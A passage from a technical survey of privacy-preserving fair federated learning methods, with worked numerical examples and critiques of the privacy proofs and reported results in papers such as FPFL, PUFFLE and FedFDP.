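Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, proposed some of the earliest methods for group fairness in federated learning. Two of them reweight the training data so that the sensitive attribute and the outcome look statistically independent. A record from group s with outcome y gets the weight

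W(s, y) = n(s) · n(y) / (n · n(s, y)),

where n(s), n(y) and n(s, y) count the records with that group, that outcome and both. In the example of 1,000 applicants, 300 of the 600 people in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B are qualified. A qualified member of group B therefore gets the weight 400 × 400 / (1,000 × 100) = 1.6, and a qualified member of group A gets 0.8. Unqualified people get 1.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B. With these weights, 40 per cent of each group counts as qualified.

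In the local version, each client calculates the weights from its own records and sends nothing extra. This reduced bias on Adult even when one group made up only 1 per cent of a client's records. It had little or no effect when each client held a single group, because every weight is then 1. It would also fail on phones, since each phone usually holds only one person's records.

In the global version, each client adds noise to its four counts and sends them to the server, which sums them, calculates common weights and sends the weights back. Each client still needs the exact attribute values to count its records and assign the weights, so the noise does not hide anyone's attribute from the client. Abay and colleagues list the method as ε-differentially private, but ε covers only this exchange of counts. The clients then train on their exact records and send updates without noise, so neither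 the updates nor the final model has a differential privacy guarantee.

Abay and colleagues conclude from a test on Adult with eight clients that the global version works down to ε = 0.4, but their figures show no clear threshold. Over three runs each, the average gap in true positive rates was 0.00 at ε = 0.8, 0.14 at ε = 0.4 and 0.04 at ε = 0.2. If each client adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, the noise in a total count at ε = 0.4 has a standard deviation of only 10. The training data had about 39,000 records, and the smallest of the four counts was over 1,000. Noise this small barely changes the weights, so something else probably caused most of the variation in the gap.

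Their third method, federated prejudice removal, penalizes each client's model during training if its predictions depend on the attribute. On the Adult dataset, it improved three of four fairness measures, but not enough to bring them within the accepted range. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance.

### Randomized response

If people do not want even the client to know their attribute, they can add the noise themselves. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to do this in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. In randomized response, a person reports their true group with probability

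π = e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε),

where k is the number of groups, and otherwise names one of the other groups at random. Any given report is at most e^ε times as likely from one group as from another, so the report satisfies local differential privacy. With two groups and ε = 1, people tell the truth with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.73. With five groups, this falls to 0.40.

False reports mix the groups and make them look more alike. Suppose a model accepts 50 per cent of the 500 people in group A and 30 per cent of the 500 in group B.

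| | Report group A | Report group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A (positive rate 0.50) | 366 | 134 |
| Members of B (positive rate 0.30) | 134 | 366 |
| Positive rate among all who report this group | 0.446 | 0.354 |

For two groups of equal size, randomized response multiplies any gap by 2π − 1, which is 0.46 here, so the true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.092. An auditor can recover the true gap by dividing by 0.46, but this multiplies the sampling variance by 1 / 0.46², or about 4.7, and the mixing of the groups adds slightly more. In this example the standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.067, and an auditor would need almost five times as many people to get the original precision.

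The problem is much worse when one group is small. If group B has only 100 of the 1,000 members, about 315 people report belonging to it, and most of them are really from group A. The gap of 0.20 appears as 0.039. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, nearly as large as the gap.

Mozannar and colleagues work out a two-step correction for unequal groups that covers any number of groups and several fairness criteria. The auditor first estimates the true group sizes. About 269 people would report group B even if it had no members, and each real member raises the expected number by 0.46, so 315 reports give an estimate of (315 − 269) / 0.46 = 100 members. The auditor then uses the estimated sizes to solve a set of linear equations for the true rates. For equalized odds, the auditor does this separately for people with each outcome, which makes the smallest groups even smaller.

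### Training on noisy attributes

A model that is exactly fair to the reported groups is also exactly fair to the true groups, if it does not use the reported groups to make predictions. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for demographic parity, equalized odds and some other criteria. In practice, a model is only approximately fair, and a small gap between the reported groups can mean a larger one between the true groups.

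If the model does use the reports, the true rates can differ even when the reported rates are equal. In the example with equal groups, a bank could equalize the reported rates at 0.446 by accepting 14.3 per cent of the rejected applicants who report group B. Some of these applicants are members of group A who reported the wrong group. The true rates become 0.519 for group A and 0.373 for group B, leaving a gap of 0.146.

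Mozannar and colleagues avoid this with a two-step method. They first train a model on half of the data, without the attribute as an input, to be approximately fair to the reported groups. They then use the other half to estimate the model's error rates for the true groups, using the correction described above, and adjust its decisions to make the estimated rates equal. On Adult, this left smaller gaps than the first step alone at every privacy level tested, but the model was less accurate. The adjustment depends on the reported group, so every new applicant must also supply a noisy report.

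The method was designed for a central learner, but a federation's clients could collect reports in the same way. It protects only the sensitive attribute, so the learner sees all other features and the outcome unaltered, and may be able to guess a person's ethnicity from their postcode. Each person should randomize once and reuse that answer, because the most frequent of ten independently randomized answers at ε = 1 is probably the true one.

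### Differential privacy for the attribute alone

A trusted party that holds the exact attributes can give a similar guarantee with less noise. Jagielski and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in one person's sensitive attribute. Training must then produce any given model with about the same probability whichever group that person belongs to. Tran and colleagues and *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) use the same definition.

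Jagielski and colleagues were responding to proposals to train fair models with secure multiparty computation, which does not limit what the finished model reveals. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that stores some of its training records in the model. If race is one of the features, the model reveals the race of everyone whose record it stores, however secure the computation was. Differential privacy prevents this, but it does not prevent inference from general patterns. If postcode predicts race almost perfectly in the population, a company that knows its customers' postcodes can still infer their race.

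They propose two algorithms, both for equalized odds. The simpler one trains a model without the attribute and then uses noisy counts to adjust its decisions for each group, so it needs the attribute at prediction time. The other needs the attribute only during training. It runs a game in which a learner picks classifiers and an auditor increases the penalties for the fairness gaps it finds, and it adds noise to both the auditor's measurements and the learner's choices. More rounds would bring the result closer to the best fair classifier if privacy were not required, but each round uses some of the privacy budget, so running more rounds requires more noise in each.

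The second algorithm also protects the other features if the learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of classifiers. In its version for infinite classes, the learner chooses among possible labellings of the actual training records, so the other features have no protection.

Tran and colleagues train neural networks for demographic parity, equalized odds or equal accuracy across groups. They add a penalty for each fairness gap to the ordinary loss and, after every pass over the data, increase the penalty in proportion to the remaining gap. Only the penalties depend on the sensitive attribute, so the method clips only that part of the gradient and scales the noise to it. This should reduce accuracy less than DP-SGD does, because DP-SGD must hide the influence of the entire record. The model does not need the attribute to make predictions. But the method treats features and outcomes as public,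 which would be a strange assumption for medical records or loan applications.

The privacy proof also underestimates how much one person's attribute can change the gradient. Let C be the clipping length, and suppose a batch contains 100 members of a group, 99 with a gradient of +C and one with −C. If the recorded group of the person with −C changes, the original group's average gradient moves from 0.98C to C, a shift of 0.02C, but the proof bounds this shift at C/99, or about 0.01C. The same error affects the group that the person joins, so in the worst case the method adds about half the noise that its stated privacy budget requires. The amount of noise also depends on the size of the smallest group in the batch, which is itself private.

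Tran and colleagues extend the method to data in which only a fraction r of people disclosed their sensitive attribute. Their formula divides the sensitivity by r, so the noise doubles if half the values are missing. However, they write that less noise is needed when values are missing, which contradicts the formula.

In another arrangement, a third party holds the sensitive attributes. In *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019), a data centre holds the features and outcomes and generates random models. The third party tells the centre which models' predictions have little correlation with the attribute, and the centre builds its final model from those. According to the paper, the attribute stays private because the centre never receives it.

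But the protocol adds no noise to the third party's answers, so it is vulnerable to the attack Ferry and colleagues describe, which uses repeated fairness answers. Suppose the data cover two women and two men, and the centre learns that a model accepting only the first and second person is fair. Those two must be of different sexes. If a model accepting only the first and third is unfair, those two must be of the same sex. The centre can now divide all four people into two same-sex pairs, and if it knows one person's sex, it can work out everyone's.

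### AFed: labels that stay on the client

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AFed*, aim for demographic parity without giving the server access to clients' data. Their clients still need the sensitive attribute of every training record. The method addresses a different gap in knowledge: a client with few members of a group cannot learn from its own data how a model treats that group. Training has three parts:

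1. Each client trains a network that compresses a record into 64 numbers. One output of the network predicts the outcome, and another predicts the sensitive attribute.
2. A generator learns to produce artificial compressed records for either group. In the AFed-G variant, the server trains it with the help of the clients' attribute classifiers. In AFed-GAN, the clients train it against a second network that tries to distinguish artificial records from real ones, and the server averages the results.
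3. For each real record, the client generates an artificial one from the other group and blends the two. It penalizes the model if the prediction changes as the blend shifts from one group to the other.

The printed penalty formula has no absolute value, so changes in opposite directions could cancel. This may be a misprint, since the theorem it is based on includes one.

Both variants were more accurate than federated averaging in tests with five clients on three face-image datasets and on Adult. AFed-GAN did better than AFed-G on the images. AFed-G improved little on other methods when only a fifth of the clients took part in each round. The theoretical argument for AFed assumes that the generator reproduces the distribution of all clients' data, but Chen and colleagues prove that AFed-G's training objective partly works against this.

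AFed has no formal privacy guarantee, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. It keeps the attribute labels on the client but creates a new risk, because clients upload both the compressing network and the attribute classifier. With these, the server can predict the sex or race of anyone whose features it has. Under AFed-G, the server needs a separate attribute classifier from each client.

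### Training without any labels

Some methods replace the sensitive groups with groups they find in the data. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) trains several models at once. Each client picks the model that fits its data best, trains it further, adds noise and returns it. The server then sorts the returned models into clusters and averages each cluster separately. The method doesn't need the sensitive attribute, but it makes strong assumptions. Each client's data must come from one group, which could be true of phones but not of hospitals, and the groups must differ enough for the clusters to match them.

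The experiments fit this assumption unusually well. In an image test, the majority had ordinary pictures of characters and the minority had rotated ones. The correct answer was 1 for even labels in the majority but for odd labels in the minority, although real groups seldom follow opposite rules. A single model dominated by the majority would do badly for the minority, so it is unsurprising that separate models reduced the gaps.

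The privacy guarantee is weak for models of ordinary size. Galli and colleagues use a variant of local differential privacy that makes similar models hard to distinguish but gives less protection as the models differ more. When the distance between two models equals the length of a client's update, the effective ε is the number of parameters divided by a noise setting. The image model had 206,590 parameters, so even a noise setting of 10, which cut accuracy from 0.83 to 0.69, gives an ε of about 20,700. Galli and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a meaningful guarantee, although a standard attack failed to reconstruct training images at noise settings of 1 and above. The noise is also meant to leave the clusters recognizable, so when they match the sensitive groups, as the method intends, the server can learn each client's group from its cluster.

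Minimax training makes the model as good as possible for whichever group does worst. If the groups are unknown, the designer can choose a minimum group size and minimize the average loss of the worst-off set of people of that size. No group of at least that size can then have a higher average loss. This requires no group labels, but the limit can be far above the real groups' losses. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the model is wrong about 210 people. The worst-off 400 include all of them, which gives an error rate of 0.525, whereas the real group B has 400 members and an error rate of 0.225. Training may therefore concentrate on people who are hard to classify, or whose outcomes were recorded wrongly, rather than on a disadvantaged group. The method also does not ensure demographic parity, because it limits errors rather than differences in acceptance rates.

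Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the minimax idea to mixtures of clients. It helps a sensitive group only if that group is concentrated at particular clients. AgnosticFair uses a similar idea, but its fairness constraint requires the sensitive attribute.

### Checking fairness without complete labels

An audit still needs group labels even if training did not use them. Galli and colleagues measured the gaps using the known groups in their test data. A federation that has never recorded the attribute needs another source of information, such as noisy reports, volunteers or estimates from other data.

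An audit based on volunteers can be accurate even if one group is more willing than another to disclose its membership. Mozannar and colleagues show that, for equal opportunity, it is enough that willingness to disclose is unrelated to the model's decision among qualified people in the same group. If this condition fails, the audit can mislead. The model in the example accepts 70 of the 100 qualified people in group B and 80 per cent of those in group A. Suppose 60 per cent of the accepted people in group B disclose their group, but only 30 per cent of the rejected ones do. The auditor sees 42 acceptances among 51 people, or 82 per cent, and wrongly concludes that group B does slightly better than group A.

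An auditor can also estimate group membership from other data. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. To estimate group B's true positive rate, the auditor adds up the probabilities of belonging to group B for the qualified people who were accepted, then divides by the sum for all qualified people. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the correct rate as the data grow if the probabilities take account of both the person's features and their true outcome.

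Probabilities of group membership based on features alone are generally not enough. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname and postcode belong to group B, but only a quarter of the qualified ones do. The estimate would then give these qualified people twice the weight they should have in group B's rate. Correcting this requires data on some people whose group and outcome are both known, so an audit by proxy still depends on someone having collected attribute data.

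## Training under a fairness constraint with differential privacy

A model can reveal its training records even if noise protects the fairness statistics used in training. Abay and colleagues added noise to the group counts but not to the model updates, and Tran and colleagues protected only the sensitive attribute. Several other methods try to hide a person's whole record, or all of their data, while training a model to meet a fairness criterion.

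Most of these methods build on DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient to a length C and adds noise in proportion to C. In ordinary training, a record's gradient depends only on that record and the current model, so adding a person to a batch leaves the other gradients unchanged and changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. A fairness gap, however, compares averages over groups, so adding one person can also change what the other records in the batch contribute to the update. Whether a method's privacy guarantee holds depends largely on how it accounts for this effect.

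### FPFL: a private copy of a fair model

In *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021) propose FPFL, a framework in which each client trains separate neural networks for fairness and privacy. The client trains the fair model on its exact records, without noise, and never shares it. It trains the private model to imitate the fair model's predictions and sends only the private model to the server.

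The fair model's training objective is

L₁ = prediction error + λ · fairness gap.

For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the model's average output for a group and its average output for everyone. For equalized odds, it is the same difference among people with the same true outcome. Training adjusts the model to decrease L₁ and the multiplier λ to increase L₁. As long as a gap remains, λ keeps growing, which penalizes the gap more heavily.

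The private model trains on the same records but treats the fair model's outputs as the correct answers. If the fair model gives an applicant a score of 0.7, the private model learns to output 0.7, whatever the applicant's true outcome. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The server sends out initial parameters.
2. Each client trains its fair model once.
3. Each client trains its private model with DP-SGD and sends it to the server.
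4. The server averages the private models, weighted by numbers of records, and returns the average. The clients continue from there, repeating steps 3 and 4 until the model is accurate enough.

The printed formula for the imitation loss uses the fair model's output in one place where it should use the private model's. This is evidently a misprint, because the formula as printed would reward the private model for accepting everyone.

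In FPFL, each client enforces fairness only on its own records. As with other local methods, this means the combined model may still be unfair overall and most phones cannot take part.

Padala and colleagues tested FPFL on Adult, on a bank marketing dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, and on Dutch census data. They used five clients for demographic parity and only two for equalized odds. On Adult, ordinary federated training had an accuracy of 87 per cent and a parity gap of 0.17. The fairness step without privacy reduced the gap to 0.029 and the accuracy to 85 per cent. Enforcing equalized odds reduced accuracy more, from 87 to 80 per cent, and cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.104 to 0.008.

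Padala and colleagues then added differential privacy, with ε up to 10. At ε = 10, accuracy and the parity gap on Adult were about the same as without privacy, but that is a very weak privacy guarantee. Smaller values of ε steadily lowered accuracy. The parity gap did not always change with accuracy, and the equalized odds gap showed no trend. They suspect that the clients had too few distinct records in each category.

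Their gaps also look smaller than those in papers that compare the groups directly. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the overall positive rate is 0.43, so their formula gives a parity gap of 0.07 for group A and 0.105 for group B, while the difference between the two groups is 0.175.

### The gap in FPFL's privacy proof

Padala and colleagues write that the privacy of the training data follows directly from the main theorem on DP-SGD. That theorem assumes that each record's gradient depends on no other private record. FPFL violates this assumption because each gradient depends on the fair model's prediction, and the fair model was trained on all of the client's records. Adding or removing one person's data can change the fair model, which changes the training target for every other person.

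Clipping does not limit this effect. Suppose one person's record raises the fair model's predictions by 0.01 for everyone, and a batch contains 500 people. For the model's intercept (its constant term), each record's gradient is the private model's prediction minus the target. If no gradient is long enough to be clipped, the sum over the batch therefore shifts by 500 × 0.01 = 5. With C = 1, the noise is meant to hide a shift of 1. In the worst case, all 500 gradients reverse direction and the sum shifts by about 1,000.

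The proof also uses random sampling to justify adding less noise. If each batch contains a tenth of the client's records, a given person is absent from most batches, and the paper's formula reduces the noise to a tenth of what full batches would need. But a person who is absent from a batch still influences it through the fair model's targets.

For the sensitive attribute, FPFL relies on a separate proposition that the server learns nothing more about the attribute than the differential privacy guarantee allows. The paper does not prove this proposition. It argues that the fair model is trained independently of the federated exchange, which is true but not sufficient. The private model's training does not use the attribute directly, so the attribute reaches the server mainly through the fair model's predictions, and the paper's privacy proof does not cover this route. The post-processing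 property of differential privacy does not cover it either, because the fair model is not itself private.

As published, FPFL has no valid (ε, δ) guarantee for either the records or the sensitive attribute. The guarantee would hold if the fair model did not depend on the protected people's data, for example if the client had trained it on public data. It would also hold, with the two privacy budgets added together, if the client trained the fair model with differential privacy. The actual leakage may still be small, since one record among thousands usually changes a neural network very little. But differential privacy has to hold for unusual records too, and these are the most likely to change the fair model.

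Corbucci and colleagues, whose own method appears below, describe a similar 2024 approach in which clients first train a fair proxy and then a private model based on it. They say it lacks important details about privacy accounting.

### "Local" privacy and duplicated records

Padala and colleagues call their guarantee local differential privacy, which they define as requiring any two inputs to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. If the input is a client's dataset, the server should barely be able to distinguish one client's data from another's. If the input is one person's record, each person should randomize their own data before the client sees it. DP-SGD at the client meets neither requirement, because it is designed to hide only one record among the roughly 8,000 that each of five clients holds in the Adult experiment, and the client sees every record exactly.

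Even with a valid proof, FPFL would therefore provide record-level privacy against the server, which Xue and Yu define as federated differential privacy. With ε = 1 per record, the bound for hiding all 8,000 records at once would be much weaker, at ε = 8,000. Later work, including *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), repeats the label.

The experiments weaken the guarantee further for some people, because Padala and colleagues duplicated minority records when they prepared the clients' data. DP-SGD clips each copy separately, so a person with k copies can have k times the intended influence, and their ε can be up to k times as large. With five copies, the actual ε could be 5 when the stated value is 1, and δ grows as well. Spreading the copies over several clients does not solve the problem, because the privacy losses add up across clients.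 The people with the weakest protection would then be members of the group that the fairness constraint is supposed to help.

### Adding noise to group totals

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning*, avoid the problem by having the server calculate the fairness gap from totals that already contain noise. They developed the method at Apple for federations of devices, and the unit of privacy is all of a user's data. They call it FPFL, the same name as the framework of Padala and colleagues, although the two have little in common. A clearer name is the multiplier method, because it uses an optimization technique called the modified method of differential multipliers.

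The constraint is that each group's error rate must be within a tolerance α of the overall rate. For equal opportunity, the relevant error is rejecting a qualified person. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the model rejects 60 of the 300 qualified people in group A (0.20), 30 of the 100 in group B (0.30) and 90 of all 400 (0.225). With α = 0.02, group A exceeds the tolerance by 0.005 and group B by 0.055. If gₐ is the excess for group a, the server makes two updates in each round:

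λₐ ← λₐ + γ · gₐ

w ← w − η · (∇L + Σₐ (λₐ + c · gₐ) · ∇gₐ)

Here w stands for the model parameters, L for the average loss, and γ and η for step sizes. The multiplier λₐ grows as long as group a exceeds the tolerance. The damping term, which contains c, depends on the current excess and helps training settle on a model that satisfies the constraint. Tran and colleagues' method has no damping term.

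To make these updates, the server needs only sums over users. Each selected user sends one vector with four parts:

- the gradient of the prediction loss
- the total error for each group
- the gradient of that total, from a smooth approximation of the error
- the number of relevant records in each group

A user whose data all come from one group enters zeros for the other groups, so the method can run on phones, where nobody can calculate a local gap. Each vector is clipped as a whole to length C, and Gaussian noise is added to every number in the sum. The server then calculates the gaps, the multipliers and the new model by post-processing this noisy sum. One person can still affect how the model treats everyone else, but only through the noisy sum.

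This design requires more communication than federated averaging. With two groups and 1,000 model parameters, each user sends 3,004 numbers instead of 1,000. Users also cannot take several training steps between exchanges, because if a user had data from only one group, that group's error rate would equal the overall rate in the user's own data, and the user would train as if there were no fairness constraint.

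### Who sees the exact totals

The privacy guarantee depends on who adds the noise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use a "virtual secure third party", which collects the vectors, clips them, sums them, adds the noise and sends only the result to the server. They expect secure multiparty computation to serve as the third party, so that nobody sees the exact sum.

The paper gives secure aggregation as an example of such a protocol but notes that it can only compute sums. With ordinary secure aggregation, users would therefore have to clip their own vectors, and the noise would have to come from elsewhere. If the server adds the noise after decrypting the sum, it sees the exact error totals and group counts for that round's users. To hide these from the server too, the users or the computing parties must generate the noise. The experiments simulate the noise but do not test a protocol for adding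 it.

Clipping can also distort the measured gaps. If a user's vector is twice the allowed length, clipping halves every number in it, including the error total and the record count. The user's error rate stays the same, but it counts half as much towards the group's rate. Users for whom the model works badly tend to have longer gradients, so the method may underestimate the errors of the people it is supposed to help.

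### When the noise overwhelms the constraint

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used ε = 2 in two sets of experiments. In the first, they divided Adult into about 16,000 simulated users with two records each on average, and aimed for equal opportunity with α = 0.02. In the second, they used images of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, whom they divided into three artificial groups: black pen, blue pen and, for a tenth of the people, blurred and rotated chalk. Here they aimed for equal accuracy with α = 0.04. Each gap in the table is the largest difference between any group and the overall population.

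| Task | Users per round | Private training: accuracy | Private training: gap | Multiplier method: accuracy | Multiplier method: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small network | 200 | 0.828 | 0.171 | 0.793 | 0.060 |
| Adult, small network | 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.148 | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| Adult, deeper network | 200 | 0.804 | 0.174 | 0.281 | 0.036 |
| Adult, deeper network | 1,000 | 0.847 | 0.167 | 0.848 | 0.027 |
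| Digits | 100 | 0.807 | 0.409 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Digits, reduced noise | 2,000 | 0.951 | 0.157 | 0.903 | 0.074 |

With 1,000 users per round, the method almost eliminated the gap on Adult without lowering accuracy. With 200, it failed. The deeper network was right only 28 per cent of the time, although always predicting the lower income would be right for at least 70 per cent of people. A small fairness gap means little when accuracy is this low. On the digits, the gap was small only because the model failed for every group, with an accuracy of 9 per cent, no better than guessing.

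The size of the noise explains the failure on the digits. A round with 100 users includes about ten from the chalk group, with roughly 1,100 images between them. The clipping length was 350, so even if the noise setting σ were only 1, the noise in the chalk group's image count would have a standard deviation of 350. The error total has noise of the same size. The server divides the error total by the image count, and the result can be so far off that the group doing worse appears to be doing better. The server then pushes the model in the wrong direction. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, this happened often.

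In the last row of the table, they calculated the noise as if the population were 100 times larger, about 338,000 people, because each person in a larger population is less likely to be in any given round. The gap was less than half the gap from ordinary private training but still above the tolerance. They consider such populations realistic for deployed systems. For a federation of a few hospitals that wants to protect each patient, the relevant population is the patients who take part, and a small minority group could still cause the same problem.

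In the main results table for Adult, the fair method has a gap of 0.018 with clipping and 0.001 after adding noise. The noisy run had 1,000 users per round and the other had 200, so the smaller gap does not show that noise improves fairness.

### PUFFLE's adjustable penalty

Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, let clients take several steps between exchanges, and so need less communication than the multiplier method. The user chooses a target T for the demographic parity gap, such as 0.06, and each client adjusts its training to reach it. For each batch, the client calculates two gradients for every record, one for the prediction loss and one for the gap in that batch, and combines them:

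g = (1 − λ) · g_loss + λ · g_gap.

The client trains only for accuracy when λ = 0 and only for fairness when λ = 1. It then clips the combined gradients and adds noise, as in DP-SGD.

After each step, the client subtracts the gap from the target. If the target is 0.06 and the gap is 0.16, the difference is −0.10. The setting ρ controls how much λ changes in response, so with ρ at 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. A momentum term adds part of the earlier differences to the current one. With momentum of 0.9 and the same gap at the next step, the accumulated difference is −0.19, and λ rises by another 0.095. λ always stays between 0 and 1.

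The client adds noise to the measured gap before adjusting λ. Corbucci and colleagues scale this noise on the assumption that one record can change the gap by as much as 1. A standard deviation of 1, for instance, would be ten times the difference of 0.10 in the example, so the noise would mostly determine how λ changes. This may help explain why an adjustable λ did not clearly outperform a fixed one in their experiments.

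The server provides statistics on the missing group to clients that have data on only one. After each round, the participating clients send noisy counts of positive predictions for each group. The server adds them up, calculates each group's positive rate and sends the rates to the next round's clients. A client with data only on men can then compare the men's rate in its batch with the overall rate for women. This lets PUFFLE correct some gaps that local training alone cannot. But a client with both groups still measures only its own gap, so PUFFLE would leave the model in the earlier two-bank example unchanged. Corbucci and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot handle a federation in which some clients are biased against women and others against men.

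As printed, the server's formula for the rates mistakenly divides a group's positive predictions by the positive predictions for all groups combined, instead of by the size of the group. For the 1,000 applicants, it would give 300/430 = 0.70 for group A and 130/430 = 0.30 for group B, when the correct rates are 0.50 and 0.325.

### What PUFFLE's budget leaves out

Corbucci and colleagues divide the privacy budget into three parts: ε₁ for training the model, ε₂ for adjusting λ and ε₃ for the counts sent to the server. They add the three values of ε to get the total, and do the same for δ, but the total does not cover everything in the published algorithm. They state that the unit of privacy is one record.

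The most serious problem is that the gradient of the gap depends on the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains 20 women, of whom the model accepts 9 (0.45), and 10 men, of whom it accepts 4 (0.40). Training then lowers the women's scores and raises the men's. If one more accepted man joins the batch, the men's rate becomes 5/11, or 0.455, which reverses the fairness gradients of the 30 other records. If λ = 1 and every gradient has the maximum length C, the sum can change by 61C, but the noise is meant to hide a change of only C.

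PUFFLE is based on a method for central training that calculated the fairness gap on a separate public dataset. Corbucci and colleagues present removing this dataset as an advantage, since suitable public data are often unavailable. But the public data also kept the fairness gradient independent of the private records. PUFFLE loses that protection by calculating the gap on the training batch, and its privacy analysis does not replace it.

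Some smaller omissions would be easy to correct. From the second round on, a client compares the target with the exact gap on all of its training data and sets the starting value of λ to 0 or 1 accordingly, so one record can switch training from accuracy to fairness. The client also sends the server performance measures without added noise, including its model's accuracy on the training data. The stated privacy budget covers a single training run, not the many runs used to search for good settings.

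The values of δ are large as well. Corbucci and colleagues set δ to about 1/n for the client with the fewest records, which gives 0.0008 for one dataset and 0.007 for another. This guarantee does not rule out a client publishing one randomly chosen record in full, since doing so satisfies differential privacy with δ = 1/n.

### PUFFLE's results

The experiments used celebrity photographs (CelebA), where the task was to detect a smile, and census data from the Netherlands and the US (ACS Income). Sex was the sensitive attribute in all three datasets. The table shows results for the strictest target on each dataset, which was about a quarter of the original gap.

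| | CelebA, ε = 5 | Dutch, ε = 0.5 | ACS Income, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: accuracy | 0.908 | 0.810 | 0.782 |
| Ordinary training: gap | 0.170 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Privacy only: accuracy | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.780 |
| Privacy only: gap | 0.151 | 0.234 | 0.224 |
| PUFFLE, fixed λ: accuracy | 0.775 | 0.644 | 0.776 |
| PUFFLE, fixed λ: gap | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| PUFFLE, adjustable λ: accuracy | 0.683 | 0.633 | 0.771 |
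| PUFFLE, adjustable λ: gap | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

Corbucci and colleagues report that PUFFLE reduces unfairness by up to 75 per cent and accuracy by at most 17 per cent. The first figure is about right, but the second is too low. On CelebA, accuracy with the adjustable λ fell from 0.908 to 0.683, a loss of 22.5 percentage points, or 25 per cent. Another setting in their full results, with a fixed λ and ε = 8, lost 30 per cent. The paper's text also reports a loss of 21 per cent on the Dutch data. On ACS Income, by contrast, PUFFLE removed about three quarters of the gap and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

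It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss is due to privacy. On CelebA with a target fairness gap of 0.06, fair training without privacy reached an accuracy of only 0.629, while PUFFLE with the adjustable λ reached 0.671 at ε = 5. The model without privacy had a gap of 0.003, far below the target, which probably lowered its accuracy. With a fixed λ and a target of 0.12, relaxing ε from 5 to 8 lowered accuracy from 0.830 to 0.686, although less noise should raise it. These reversals suggest that the hyperparameter search affected the results at least as much as the noise did.

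Corbucci and colleagues describe their experiments as cross-device, but their clients hold far more data than a typical phone user would contribute to such a task. With 150 clients, each holds about 1,350 photographs or 400 census records on average. Every client adds its own noise to protect single records, and this noise would probably make a client's updates useless if the client had only one person's record.

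### FedFDP: private training for even performance

*FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024) combines differential privacy with fairness between clients rather than between groups. Its criterion, called balanced performance fairness, requires similar losses for all clients. FedFDP uses no sensitive attribute and does not measure demographic parity or equalized odds.

FedFDP's technique is still useful for comparison. It multiplies each record's gradient by 1 + λΔ, where Δ is the record's loss minus the average loss across the federation. Records with a high loss get more weight, which helps clients for whom the model works badly. The average comes from the previous round, when clients added noise to their losses before reporting them. A record's gradient therefore depends only on that record and on values that are already private, as DP-SGD requires. A penalty on group gaps could in principle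 work the same way, using noisy group rates from the previous round.

However, the clipping formula wrongly omits the absolute value of the multiplier when it checks the length of the rescaled gradient. Suppose λ = 1, the average loss is 3 and a record has a loss of 1. The multiplier is then 1 + (1 − 3) = −1. If the record's gradient has length 4 and C = 1, the formula gives a rescaled length of −4 and does not clip the gradient. The record then contributes four times as much as the noise is meant to hide, and it pushes the model towards a higher loss. The privacy proof does not cover this case. Taking the absolute value, or never letting the multiplier fall below zero, would fix the problem.

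The reported results make large negative multipliers plausible. Ling and colleagues measure unfairness by the variance of the loss across clients. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this variance was 0.0039 without privacy and 23 billion with privacy at ε = 3.52. The second figure implies that the clients' losses differed by roughly 150,000, although the model classified 95 per cent of the digits correctly. A few extremely confident wrong predictions can produce such numbers. Federated averaging with the same privacy budget had a variance of 110 billion, so FedFDP did better by this measure, but comparing variances this large gives little information about how evenly the model served the clients.

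### FedPF: randomizing the attribute before training

A more recent method, FedPF, returns to group fairness but protects less. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) present it in *Accurate Target Privacy Preserving Federated Learning Balancing Fairness and Utility*, with demographic parity or equalized odds as the goal. Like Jagielski and colleagues, they set up training as a game between a learner and an auditor. Each client is a learner and minimizes its loss plus a fairness penalty. The server is the auditor and raises the multiplier on the penalty while the fairness gap is too large.

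FedPF uses randomized response to hide the sensitive attribute, with the same probabilities as in the survey method described earlier. If a client randomizes each attribute once and training uses only the randomized values, all later calculations are post-processing with respect to the attribute. Training can then run for any number of rounds, with penalties that depend on whole batches, without using more of the privacy budget. This avoids the difficulty that undermines the proofs of FPFL and PUFFLE, but the guarantee is narrower because the other features and the true outcomes get no differential privacy.

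Sun and colleagues report reducing discrimination by up to 42.9 per cent on Adult, COMPAS and a bank dataset. They also argue that privacy and fairness unavoidably conflict, because the noise added for privacy hides the differences between groups that training must correct. Their formula for this effect in effect assumes that the groups are equally large, so it understates how much the noise hides when one group is small.

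Privacy and fairness conflict less with more data. With Mozannar and colleagues' correction, a federation with millions of records could detect a fairness gap at a privacy level that would hide it in a federation with a few thousand.

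## Reweighting training samples from securely computed counts

Reweighting compares the groups only once, before training, and publishes a few weights. Each record's gradient then depends only on the record, the current model and the public weights, which avoids the problem that undermines the privacy proofs of FPFL and PUFFLE. If noise protects the counts used to compute the weights, ordinary DP-SGD can protect the training.

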